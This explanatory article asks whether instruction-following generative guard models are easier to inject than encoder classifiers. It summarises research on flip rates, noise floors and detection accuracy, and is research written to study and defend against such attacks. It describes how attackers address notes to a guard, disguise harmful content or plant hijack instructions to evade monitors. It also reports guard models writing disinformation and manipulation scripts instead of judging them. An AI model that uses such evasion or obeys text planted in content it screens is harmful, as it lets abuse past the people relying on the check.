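# Whether following instructions makes generative guard models easier to inject than encoder classifiers

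## How guard models read text, and what it means to address one

A guard model is a machine-learning model that labels text as safe or unsafe, or as an attack or not, so that another system can act on the label. Companies use guard models to stop harmful requests to chatbots and harmful replies from them, and to screen users' posts on forums and marketplaces. When a language model reads emails, web pages or documents for a user, developers also use guard models to look for prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in the text to divert the language model from its task.

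Most guards follow one of two designs. An encoder classifier is a fairly small model of the same type as BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. It reads a whole text at once and outputs scores over a fixed set of labels. A generative guard is a language model that reads a description of its task in its prompt and gives a verdict as text, or as probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of a word).

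The writer of a text that a guard model will judge can include a message to the guard, such as a claim that someone has already checked the content. One view holds that such a message can change the verdict of a generative guard, which follows instructions, but not that of an encoder classifier, which cannot follow them. Testing this view requires knowing how each design processes a message and being able to tell whether a guard followed an instruction or only reacted to the change in wording.

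### One message through an encoder classifier

Suppose someone posts "Selling stolen card numbers, message me for the price" on an online marketplace. The marketplace runs an encoder classifier that its engineers trained on thousands of posts labeled safe or unsafe. A tokenizer splits the post into about ten tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. The network's layers then adjust each token's numbers using all the other tokens, before and after it, and the last layer reduces the result to one score per label. If the scores were 2 for unsafe and −1 for safe, the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities that add up to one, would give "unsafe" a probability of e² / (e² + e⁻¹), or about 0.95. The text passes through the network once, and the network can return only scores for those two labels.

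Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a released model of this kind. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes it as a lightweight classifier, built on DeBERTa, a descendant of BERT, that looks for explicit jailbreaking techniques (ways of talking a model out of its safety rules). Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* lists its two labels, benign and malicious, and uses the probability of "malicious" as the risk score. On Meta's *prompt guard* page, a plain greeting scores 0.001 and a text with an order to drop earlier instructions scores 1.000.

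The input to such a model doesn't include a description of what to look for. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* says that Prompt Guard 2 outputs only labels and needs no particular prompt structure, unlike Llama Guard, Meta's generative guard. The marketplace's classifier likewise never receives the marketplace's rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier infers the policy behind its labels from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

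Encoder classifiers also have a limited window. Prompt Guard 2 takes 512 tokens, and Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning each. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of widely downloaded injection detectors, covers models with windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens. Most are encoders, and one is a generative classifier with 1.5 billion parameters. The two designs overlap somewhat in this collection. Some of the newer classifiers build on Qwen3, a generative model family, and one encoder, Sheltron, takes tokens that mark a text's role and source and can accept a trusted segment stating what the user wants.

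A guard system classifies a text as unsafe if its score is at or above a threshold. With two labels, picking the more likely one is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5, but an operator can choose another. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set each detector's threshold so that it would flag about one in a hundred harmless prompts. The resulting thresholds were 0.004 for the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, 0.021 for the smaller one, and 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, a DeBERTa classifier from another vendor. A text that scores 0.01 would be flagged as an attack at the first threshold but not at the other two.

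Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases the false-negative rate, the share of attacks or harmful items that the guard passes as safe. The threshold also determines whether a change in score changes the verdict. If added text lowers a score from 0.6 to 0.4, the verdict changes at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.02.

### The same message through a generative guard

The simplest generative guard is a prompted judge, a general instruction-tuned model that a developer prompts to act as a guard without fine-tuning it for the task. Biswas built one from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by asking it whether an input contained a prompt injection and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. For the marketplace, the prompt would contain a question about fraud followed by the post, and the developer could apply a threshold to the probability of "Yes", just as with the encoder's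 0.95.

A reasoning guard is a generative guard that writes out reasoning before its verdict. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions of about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It takes both a policy and the content to classify as input. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* tells developers to put the policy in the system message, the part of the prompt reserved for the operator, and the content in the user message. The marketplace's policy might label offers to trade stolen payment details as violations (1) and news reports and warnings about card theft as safe (0). The guide recommends that a policy also include definitions and short borderline examples, and puts the best length at roughly 400 to 600 tokens.

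The model then responds in two parts. In a reasoning channel, it applies the policy to the post and reasons that the rule on payment details applies because the post offers card numbers for sale and calls them stolen. In an output channel, it gives the label, 1. Developers can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high. The downstream system usually acts only on the label, so it has no score to compare with a threshold unless the developer also extracts the probabilities behind the final token.

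The marketplace can change its rules by editing the policy, whereas an encoder classifier would need new training. But OpenAI says the model is slow and expensive to run at scale, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. OpenAI itself uses both designs for some topics. Small, fast classifiers pick out content in a sensitive area, and a reasoning model reviews it.

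Researchers can measure how much a guard's verdict depends on the policy text by deleting the policy. *LPG* (2026), a paper on policy guardrails, did this with Qwen3-4B, the same model with its reasoning mode switched on, and DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard. With no policy in the prompt, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points, and F1, a combined measure of how many violations a guard finds and how many of its alarms are right, fell below 6% as the models defaulted to "safe". *LPG* then removed only the rule that an unsafe item broke, which made "safe" the correct answer. Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" on 64% of the items, the reasoning version on 82%, and DynaGuard-8B on 36%. A generative guard's verdict therefore depends on what its prompt contains, and fine-tuning for one task may weaken that dependence.

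These experiments changed the operator's wording, which is how the designers intended the models to be used. The difficulty is that the text being judged is in the same prompt.

### Obedience and evasion

Classifier-addressed text is wording inside the judged content that is addressed to the guard and is meant to get a particular verdict. It differs from ordinary prompt injection, which targets the language model that will process the document after the guard screens it. An attacker can put both into one document.

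Suppose the card seller adds a line telling the moderation system that staff have approved the post and that the right label is "safe". The generative guard flagged the post without this line but now outputs 0, which is obedience because it treated the line as an instruction. Suppose instead that the seller writes nothing to the moderation system and hides the offer in four paragraphs about clearing out a garage. The encoder's score drops from 0.95 to 0.3, below a threshold of 0.5, and the post goes through. This is evasion, because the verdict changed when the content looked different and there was no instruction to follow. Both terms describe how the text led to the verdict, and neither implies that a guard has intentions.

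Evasion can happen to either design. Text addressed to the classifier can also cause it, which makes evasion hard to distinguish from obedience. The seller's line about staff approval is a request, but it also adds twenty calm words about moderation to a post about card numbers, which dilutes the incriminating part and shifts the topic. If such words appeared mostly in harmless posts during training, an encoder's score may fall even though the encoder cannot carry out a request. The score can also rise, since a detector trained on attacks may treat a commanding tone as a sign of one. So if a guard's verdict changes from "unsafe" to "safe" when the line is added, that does not prove the guard obeyed it.

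Biswas ran an experiment that shows how strong the effect of mere surroundings can be. He took instructions with harmless wording that would nonetheless hijack a language model's output, and surrounded each with up to 600 characters of filler. In one version the filler was a coherent, innocent document, in the other neutral padding of the same length. ProtectAI-v2 gave the two versions similar scores when there was no filler. At 600 characters its average attack score was 0.007 inside the coherent document and 0.600 inside the padding. Length cannot account for the gap, because both versions were equally long. The innocent document itself pushed the score down, and it contained no message to the guard at all. (Prompt Guard 2 scored the same instructions near zero throughout, with or without filler, so there was no signal for the surroundings to suppress.)

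### Measuring obedience

The basic measure is the flip rate, the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong when someone adds text. For harmful content and a note addressed to the guard it is a conditional probability:

flip rate = P(verdict safe after the note | verdict unsafe before, content unsafe)

Only attacks that the guard originally caught count, since it had already missed the others. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, used the same construction on models that grade answers. He appended a note to the worse of two responses and counted the verdicts that were right without the note and wrong with it. The graders included decision models, which return probabilities for typed questions about a text in one pass, without generating text.

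A flip rate by itself counts every flip, whatever the cause. The control is to compute the same rate for a neutral note of equal length, one that says something irrelevant and asks for nothing:

estimated obedience = flip rate (note to the guard) − flip rate (neutral note)

In an invented example, a guard receives 1,000 harmful posts and flags 800, a false-negative rate of 20%. When experimenters end each flagged post with a note addressed to the guard, 200 of the 800 pass, a flip rate of 25%. When they instead end the original posts with a neutral note of the same length, 80 of the 800 pass, a flip rate of 10%. The 15-point difference, or 120 posts, is the estimate of the guard's obedience to the note. Reporting the 25% alone would overstate obedience by two thirds.

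The false-negative rate for the same run measures the attacker's overall gain, whereas the flip rate measures only how often the note turned a correct flag into a miss. If the note also made the guard flag 20 of the 200 posts it had missed before, the guard would now miss 180 + 200 = 380 posts, and its false-negative rate would rise from 20% to 38%, or 18 points.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the neutral note. Biswas's filler experiment implies that equal length is not enough, because padding and coherent prose of the same length can move a score in opposite directions. The neutral note should therefore be an ordinary sentence in an ordinary style. If the note to the guard contains words like "approved" and "safe", a stricter control would use the same words about something else, such as a toy that inspectors approved as safe for children. Any difference that remains after subtracting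 the control's effect is more plausibly due to the request. The difference can also be negative, if commanding language makes a detector more likely to flag the text than neutral prose does. An encoder that gains detections this way has reacted to the wording and has not resisted the instruction in any useful sense.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) include such a control in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They tested whether a judge that compares two answers changes its choice when a note attributes one answer to an assistant with a given identity, such as a refugee, and used "software engineer" as a neutral identity. For the typical decision model, the identity notes changed 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance and the neutral note changed 4. Without the neutral note, those 3 changes would have looked like the effect of naming a social group rather than of adding a note.

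### The noise floor

"Beyond chance" in that comparison refers to the noise floor, which is how often a guard's verdict changes on identical input. An encoder classifier running on fixed hardware returns practically the same score each time. Generative guards often draw their words at random from the probabilities the model computes, and a reasoning guard can reach a different verdict because its reasoning differed between runs. Results can also vary when a service runs the model remotely. *Prism-1* (2026) sent two commercial decision models many copies of the same question within one request, and the answers changed in 1.3% of cases for Jev and 0.7% for Mercury Decide. Subramanian sent 50 items twice to five hosted decision models. Four repeated every verdict and the fifth repeated 96%, though most of the probabilities behind the verdicts shifted a little. He did not run this test on the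 generative judges.

Lukassen and colleagues sent every unaltered prompt twice to measure the noise floor, which is how often a model changes its verdict when the prompt stays the same. On open-ended questions, the five generative judges from 2026 changed between 1.8% and 9.3% of their verdicts, while six of the eight decision models changed fewer than 0.3%. On questions with a definite answer, the generative judges changed at most 2.6%. A noise floor measured on easy items therefore doesn't predict the noise on hard ones, and experimenters have to measure it on the items they use for the attack.

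The two designs can have very different floors, meaning the verdict changes that a plain repetition produces, and this can reverse a comparison between them. Lukassen and colleagues found that the typical decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 generative judge in eight of eleven tests when they counted raw changes of verdict, but in only three after they subtracted the floor.

In the invented case above, suppose that 16 of the 800 flagged posts pass when they are sent again unchanged, a noise floor of 2%. The neutral note's 10% already includes those flips, so subtracting it removes the noise along with the effects of length and topic. The other 8 points of that 10% measure the effect of irrelevant text by itself. The noise floor still helps in judging whether the difference left after the subtraction could be noise. A difference of 15 points on 800 posts is well above the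 floor, but a difference of 1 point is not, and a few flips among 50 posts may only show that the guard is noisy on close calls. Lukassen and colleagues found that most added cues take effect mainly on close calls. Excluding the two tests in which even confident verdicts changed, 30% of the decision models' verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, against 3% of those above 0.9. Two guards that are equally likely to obey instructions can therefore have different flip rates if one of them scored most of the harmful posts just over its threshold.

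## The case that a guard able to follow instructions can be given them

The argument that generative guards are easier to inject starts from the fact that one prompt holds both the operator's task description and the text to be judged. The network's design doesn't mark which tokens carry the operator's authority, so a sentence in the judged text can compete with the description. An encoder classifier has no description to override and can output only fixed labels. If the argument is right, the card seller's line about staff approval acts as a rival instruction to the marketplace's generative guard, whereas an encoder would process it only as twenty more words to classify.

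### A task made of text

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 papers, give a formula for a language model that evaluates text:

R = P_θ(X, C)

Here X is the text to evaluate, C is the context (instructions, criteria and sometimes worked examples), R is the verdict, and θ stands for the model's parameters, which stay fixed while the model is in use. Turning a fraud detector into a spam detector therefore requires changing C. The prompted judges in *RedTWIZ* (2025), a paper on automated attacks against language models, work this way. They use Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, and C is a template that follows a competition's annotation guidelines.

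For an encoder classifier, the formula would be R = P_θ(X). There is no C because training has already put the task into θ. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained encoders like this on texts labeled by a majority vote of language-model judges.

Many generative guards are also trained for their task, so the task sits partly in θ and partly in C. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the wording of C matters by running five such guards on 1,445 prompts with seven templates. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, while that of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. All the templates contained a request for a safety verdict, so Qwen3Guard's stability doesn't show what it would do if the judged text contained a request for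 a different one. But a guard whose accuracy barely changes with its template resembles an encoder in this respect, and the argument applies less strongly to it than to a prompted judge.

### One sequence and no binding mark

The formula keeps X and C apart, but the model computes its verdict from the two joined together. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, write the input as s‖u, trusted text from the developer followed by untrusted text from anyone else. The model looks up each token's embedding, the numbers that represent it, in the same table for both parts, so the word "safe" enters the network as identical numbers whether it comes from the marketplace's policy or the seller's post. Pant and colleagues compared collections of operators' system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that 61.5% to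 82.3% of the tokens in the system prompts, depending on the tokenizer, also appeared in the user messages.

A guard can still use other clues. The policy usually comes first, special marker tokens separate the system message from the user message, and training teaches a model to give the two messages different weight. Pant and colleagues don't think these clues are enough, because a token's position doesn't show who wrote it and an attacker may be able to write marker tokens into the content. A service could prevent the latter by refusing to turn typed text into marker tokens. The content would still enter the computation behind the verdict, because the guard has to process it to judge it.

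Current chat models do receive signs of who wrote what, so the claim that nothing marks authority is too strong for them. However, the rest of the network can override those signs. Some designs supply more than the usual markers. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE, which gives instruction tokens and data tokens different embeddings from the first layer on. They also exclude three kinds of system from their result: networks with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, networks that block attention from untrusted text to the parts that make decisions, and systems in which something outside the network decides.

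### What the inseparability proof establishes

Pant and colleagues set out to prove that no defense inside an ordinary network can be perfect. They define a property, semantic-faithful control, which requires that a model's consequential decisions, such as refusing a request or authorizing a tool, stay the same whenever two untrusted texts mean the same thing for the task:

if u and u′ are equivalent, then Π Y(s‖u) = Π Y(s‖u′)

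Y is the model's probability distribution over actions, and Π keeps only the consequential ones. For a guard, the consequential action would be the verdict.

Their proof begins with the difficulty of telling who wrote a piece of text from its representation inside the network. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong at a rate of

½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of representations and 1 when the distributions never overlap. Suppose that a certain internal feature is present for 90% of instructions and 20% of user content. TV is then 0.7, and the best rule, which guesses "instruction" whenever the feature is present, errs 15% of the time. Next, Pant and colleagues show that attention, the mechanism by which each token's numbers take in those of other tokens, carries untrusted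 text into the computation of the decision. Finally, they argue that people can word the same content in endlessly many ways, that training covers finitely many of them, and that nothing extends the correct treatment to the rest. They conclude that perfect semantic-faithful control is impossible.

The proof assumes that the mark of authority is missing. The theorem covers only networks without enforced separation, so anyone applying it to a particular guard first has to show that the guard is one of them. The proof also assumes that representations overlap deep in the network. Pant and colleagues support this second assumption with a measurement on Llama 3.1 8B, using a statistical distance that grows as two groups of texts become easier to tell apart. Between 300 instruction texts and 300 user texts, the distance was 0.61 at the first layer they measured, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer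 31. They read this as a partial separation that fades toward the output. But the measurement compares averages over whole texts from two collections, so differences in topic and style affect the distance as well as differences in role. The distance also doesn't translate into a rate at which the model would mistake content for instructions.

The conclusion is also stronger than the earlier steps support. With any learned model, good behavior on some wordings doesn't guarantee good behavior on others. It doesn't follow that some wording must flip the decision, yet the proof ends by treating the missing guarantee as an actual failure. A guard that labeled everything unsafe would satisfy the property, though it would be useless. In their discussion, Pant and colleagues claim only that no mechanism inside the network can guarantee the property. Their behavioral test fits this weaker claim. They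 tried five injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused the harmful request every time. Only the length, framing and wording of the replies changed.

The proof also does not single out instructions. Its main examples of equivalent texts are encodings, look-alike characters and meaningless strings added to a request, which are closer to evasion than to instructions a guard might obey. If an operator defined a seller's claim of staff approval as irrelevant to fraud, the theorem would cover that claim too, but only as another variation that training might have missed.

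Pant and colleagues never discuss a classifier that has no trusted text in its input. For such a classifier, s is empty, so untrusted text has nothing to be confused with and the error formula has nothing to compare. The claim about finite training still applies, since an encoder also learns from a limited number of examples and sellers can word an offer of stolen cards in endless ways. The proof therefore gives no reason to think encoders are safer. The part that still applies is a limit on robustness to rewording, which holds for both designs.

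An encoder's task is in its parameters, which no sentence in the input can change while the model is running. Some encoders, such as Sheltron, can also accept a trusted statement of what the user wants. This puts part of the task in the input, so the question of who wrote which text arises for them as it does for generative guards.

The fixed labels support the argument less than they seem to. Meta's first Prompt Guard could output only "benign", "injection" or "jailbreak", but a developer can restrict a generative guard in much the same way by reading only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", as Biswas did with his prompted judge. A note in the content can still change those probabilities.

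### Google's two classifiers

Developers of generative guards have raised the same worry about their own systems. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested defenses for Google's Gemini models that act for a user and read emails or calendar entries strangers may have written. One defense was a prompted judge much like Biswas's, a separate language model that also received the retrieved data. Shi and colleagues list among its limitations that an attacker could address an injection to the judge itself, because it reads that data directly.

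They state this as a possibility but did not measure it. In the detailed tests they report for this classifier, the attackers optimized their text against Gemini, not the classifier. It caught between 95.7% and 97.6% of the attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro and raised a false alarm on 31.1% of harmless examples. Neither figure measures how it would react to text addressed to it.

Shi and colleagues also built a variant that never receives the retrieved data. It judges whether the action Gemini proposes is plausible given the user's request. If the user asked for an email summary and Gemini prepares to send an email, the classifier can flag the mismatch without knowing what the original email contained. This was the strongest defense they tested, and it kept a high detection rate when the attackers adapted to it. The design supports the argument because it protects the classifier by keeping the attacker's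 words out of its prompt.

This variant has its own weaknesses. An attacker whose goal resembles the user's can evade it, for instance by redirecting emails that the user asked Gemini to forward. An attacker could also get Gemini to write a proposed action that contains a message to the classifier, though this requires two successful injections in a row. The variant may flag legitimate actions that look unrelated to the request. It also doesn't help the marketplace, where the guard must read a post to decide whether it is fraudulent.

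Shi and colleagues report two further findings about Gemini as an assistant that are also relevant to guards. The first is that models that follow instructions better are in some cases easier to attack, as the argument predicts. The second is that training can weaken this link without removing it. After Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks, one automated attack method succeeded in 53.6% of cases on an email task, compared with 99.8% for Gemini 2.0. On a calendar task that the training had not covered, the same method still succeeded in 94.6% of cases, compared with 100% before. Shi and colleagues also warn that a model that cannot follow instructions faithfully should not be mistaken for a secure one.

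### Guards that answered the request

Young found a more visible failure when he gave ten generative guards the 1,445 prompts, of which 935 were harmful or were jailbreak attempts and 510 were harmless. Two of the guards sometimes wrote what the prompt asked for instead of judging it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses, and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. According to Young, the output included disinformation articles and scripts for manipulating people. He suggests that these guards fell back on their earlier training as chat assistants, and relates the failure to prompt injection.

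An encoder classifier cannot fail like this, because it cannot write text. The finding is good evidence that a generative guard can treat the content it is checking as a request to itself, but weaker evidence that it will change its verdict when told to. The prompts were requests that a chatbot might receive, and none of the examples Young gives told a guard which label to return. A guard that writes an article has also returned no verdict, so whether the harmful prompt passes depends on the system around it. An operator who blocks everything without a valid label would stop these prompts, along with some harmless messages.

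The rates are uncertain. Young identified the failures with an automated search for long, conversational replies and checked only a sample by hand. He also limited every reply to 128 tokens, or about a hundred words, so the articles and scripts must have been short or cut off. The format of the prompts may have caused some of the failures. When he tried other templates on Nemotron-Safety-8B, between 13% and 21% of its replies contained no verdict that his software could recognize. He reports that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly blocked 49.9% of the harmful prompts and wrongly allowed 12.5%. If both figures refer to the same prompts, about 38% received neither verdict, far more than the share of replies in which it wrote content. A guard can produce similar output when it doesn't recognize its input format and when it follows a request in the text it is checking, and Young's design doesn't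 separate the two causes.

### Obedience as an alarm

Some researchers have turned the weakness into a detection method called known-answer detection, which tests whether a text contains a planted instruction by checking whether a language model follows it. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The defender generates a random string, the secret key, then instructs a detection model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, and appends the suspect text. If the model returns the key, the defender treats the text as clean. If the key is missing, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text, and the defender treats the text as contaminated.

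The method works only if generative models follow planted instructions even when the operator has just told them not to, so its success rate is evidence for the argument. Liu and colleagues tested it with Mistral-7B, a general model without special training, on seven kinds of application such as spam detection and summarization. The model failed to return the key in 1% to 10% of cases when the text was clean, and in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the planted task, when the text carried an instruction from an automatically optimized attack. The failures on clean text serve as a rough baseline, though a neutral note of equal length would be a stricter control. The attack texts also contained strings chosen by an optimizer, which may make a model fail even if it doesn't follow any instruction.

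Asking the model directly worked much worse. When Liu and colleagues prompted the same Mistral-7B to say whether a text contained injected instructions, it answered "yes" for 89% to 100% of clean texts, depending on the application. It missed 8% to 21% of the attacks for six of the seven planted tasks, and every attack for the seventh, which was to detect hate speech. Since it answered "yes" for nearly all other texts, its output for the seventh task may well have been an answer to the hate-speech question. Liu and colleagues don't test that explanation, and it leaves open why the other six tasks had no such effect.

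DataSentinel, their improved version, makes the detection model more obedient on purpose. They write g for the detection model, s_d for the instruction to repeat the key k, x_c for a contaminated text and x_t for a clean one. Training adjusts g to minimize

−ℓ(k, g(s_d‖x_c)) + β ℓ(k, g(s_d‖x_t))

averaged over many texts. The loss ℓ is small when the output is close to the key, so the first term rewards the model for losing the key on contaminated text and the second for returning it on clean text, with β setting the balance. Between rounds of training, an optimizer searches for contaminated texts that the current model would pass as clean, and the next round includes them. After three rounds, DataSentinel raised false alarms on at most 1% of clean texts in any application and missed at most 1% of the optimized attacks on which known-answer detection had missed up to 21%. Choudhary, Anshumaan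 and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, later found that attackers can defeat this kind of detection, including versions with specially trained models.

One weakness that Liu and colleagues found in DataSentinel matters more for guard models. When they tested it against attacks designed with knowledge of it, it missed at most 6% of them in every application except sentiment analysis, where it missed 87% when the planted instruction also asked for sentiment analysis. They explain that an attacker who wants a different answer to the same question doesn't need an instruction, and can alter the data until the model does its own task and gets it wrong. The card seller is always in this position, because the marketplace's guard is supposed to label the post and the seller wants it to return the other label. The seller can ask for that label or disguise the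 offer, and a check that uses a secret key can detect only the request.

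## The case that encoder classifiers are no safer

The card seller needs only the label "safe", and he can try to get it from an encoder classifier by disguising his offer. So even if an encoder cannot obey a sentence in the text, it may be no safer. A missed attack harms the marketplace equally whatever caused it, so a comparison of the two designs should count all wrong verdicts, not only those caused by obedience. An operator who chose an encoder to rule out obedience might let more attacks through in total.

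Most of the evidence for this view comes from research on prompt injection detection, because researchers there have tested encoders and generative models on the same texts.

### What three encoders react to

Biswas varied an instruction's wording and its surroundings separately to find out what an encoder reacts to when it scores an injection. He tested ProtectAI-v2 and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 (86 million and 22 million parameters). Some instructions asked for something harmful, and others were the benign-worded hijack instructions from his filler experiment, such as one that would make a language model reply in another language. He submitted each instruction once by itself and once inside an ordinary document. The instructions and documents stayed the same throughout, so differences in score come from the wording or the placement.

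A detector that recognizes injection should give a benign-worded instruction a low score by itself and a high score inside a document. By itself it is a request that any user might make, but inside an email it is an outsider's attempt to steer the model that reads the email. The average scores did not follow this pattern for any of the encoders:

| Encoder | Benign-worded, alone | Benign-worded, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
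|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

ProtectAI-v2's score for the benign-worded instruction should have risen once a document surrounded it, but it fell from 0.523 to 0.070. The filler experiment had already ruled out added length as the cause. An attacker who plants instructions in emails or web pages gets innocent surrounding text without extra effort.

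Biswas attributes these results to content-keying, which means scoring a text by its wording or topic rather than by whether someone has planted an instruction in it. The term best fits the larger Prompt Guard 2, whose scores depended on how harmful the wording was and barely changed with placement. It fits the smaller version less well, because that model gave harmful and benign-worded instructions almost the same score when they stood alone. ProtectAI-v2 scored the benign-worded instruction higher than the harmful one, so it was reacting to something other than harm, perhaps to phrasing that sounds like a command.

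Average scores also don't show whether a classifier flagged a given text. For the benign-worded instruction in a document, the average was 0.070 for ProtectAI-v2 and 0.005 for the larger Prompt Guard 2. These are above the thresholds Biswas had set for the two models, 0.028 and 0.004, so both must have flagged at least some of these texts. He labels the experiment exploratory because he planned it only after seeing his main results.

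Those main results do count verdicts. Biswas took 150 hijack instructions from BIPIA, a public collection of injections, and placed each at the end of an email or a table. ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69% of them, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97%. He also ran these and 60 harmful instructions on two small open language models, where 41% and 43% took effect. The instructions that ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed worked about as often (38% to 44%) as those they caught (37% to 46%), so the misses were not just weak attacks that would have failed anyway.

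### A prompted judge on the same texts

Biswas gave the same collections to his prompted judge and set its threshold by the same rule as the encoders'.

| | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections missed | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Harmful instructions in documents missed | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
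| Hijack instructions in documents missed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| Harmless documents flagged | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Harmless prompts with trigger words flagged | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.9% |
| AUROC on hijack instructions | 0.424 | 0.625 | 0.585 | 0.909 |

The judge missed far fewer direct injections than any encoder and raised the fewest false alarms on harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. It missed more hijack instructions than ProtectAI-v2 or the larger Prompt Guard 2, but those two encoders flagged 40% and 15% of the harmless documents, while the judge flagged almost none. Comparing miss rates at one threshold can therefore mislead.

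AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes the threshold from the comparison. The curve plots the share of attacks a detector catches against the share of harmless texts it flags, as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest. The area under the curve equals a probability:

AUROC = P(a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text)

with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores at random has 0.5. ProtectAI-v2's 0.424 means that a harmless document outscored a document with a hijack instruction more often than not. No choice of threshold can repair that. When Biswas reset the encoders' thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless documents, they missed between 96% and 100% of the hijack instructions. The judge's 0.909 means that its scores mostly put the attacks above the harmless documents and that its threshold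 was in the wrong place. An operator with a sample of his own documents could lower it and catch more.

These rates also show how much obedience the judge could afford. Suppose that notes addressed to the guard change only the judge's verdicts. The judge then stays ahead of an encoder as long as its flip rate is below

(FNR of the encoder − FNR of the judge) / (1 − FNR of the judge)

where FNR is the false-negative rate without any note. For direct injections and the larger Prompt Guard 2 this is (0.532 − 0.312) / (1 − 0.312), or about 0.32. Notes would have to turn nearly a third of the judge's correct flags into misses before the encoder drew level. The real margin is smaller, because a note that Biswas tried made the judge miss more attacks and the encoders fewer. For hijack instructions the judge has no margin at all at its original threshold, since it already missed more than that encoder.

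The judge is also about 80 times the size of the larger Prompt Guard 2. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed more than the larger one on every kind of attack, so some of the judge's lead may come from its size rather than its design.

### How far the judge's lead extends

Newer and larger judges outperform encoders by more. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on 100 tool results that contained a planted instruction, and on harmless controls made by replacing each instruction with filler. Five prompted judges, including GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3, caught 95% to 98% of the attacks without a false alarm, as did the decision model Jev. Of the two Prompt Guard 2 encoders, the larger caught 64% and the smaller 11%, with false alarms on 5% and 4% of the controls, even after the experimenters adjusted the threshold. Llama Guard 3, a generative guard that Meta fine-tuned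 to sort content into hazard categories, caught 30% and flagged 9% of the controls. It did worse than the larger encoder, so generating a verdict does not by itself make a guard good at this task.

A test with a different kind of attack gave a similar ranking. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, collected 770 harmless messages to chatbots run by Singapore's public service and generated 159 attacks with an automated method. They scored each guard by F1. With precision as the share of alarms that are right and recall as the share of attacks caught, the formula is

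F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Prompt Guard had an F1 of 0.23, ProtectAI's detector 0.35, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 0.80, and the prompted judges between 0.81 and 0.87. A guard that flagged all 929 messages would have had an F1 of 0.29, higher than Prompt Guard's, from a precision of 0.17 and a recall of 1.

The test put the encoders at a disadvantage, though. Many of the attacks were harmful requests presented as fiction, research or an emergency, whereas Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to find explicit jailbreaking techniques. Le and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.5 for every guard, far above the 0.004 that Biswas's rule gave for the larger Prompt Guard 2. They wrote the judges' prompt themselves, and it instructs the model to look past the fictional and academic framing that their attacks used. The dataset is private, so nobody else can check how closely the prompt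 matches the attacks.

The prompt can matter more than the design. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran Llama-3.1-8B as a judge on 10,054 prompts with four versions of its task description. With the plainest version, it caught 11.0% of the indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of the harmless prompts. Naming indirect injection in the description raised the detection rate to 23.5%, with 0.5% false alarms, and adding three worked examples raised it to 46.0%, with 3.5% false alarms. Casting the model as a security analyst raised it to 93.0%, but the judge then flagged 18.9% of the harmless prompts overall and 91.1% of the harmless emails in one collection. An operator who replaced an encoder with a small judge and a one-line prompt could easily end up with a worse guard.

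### Words that set off an alarm

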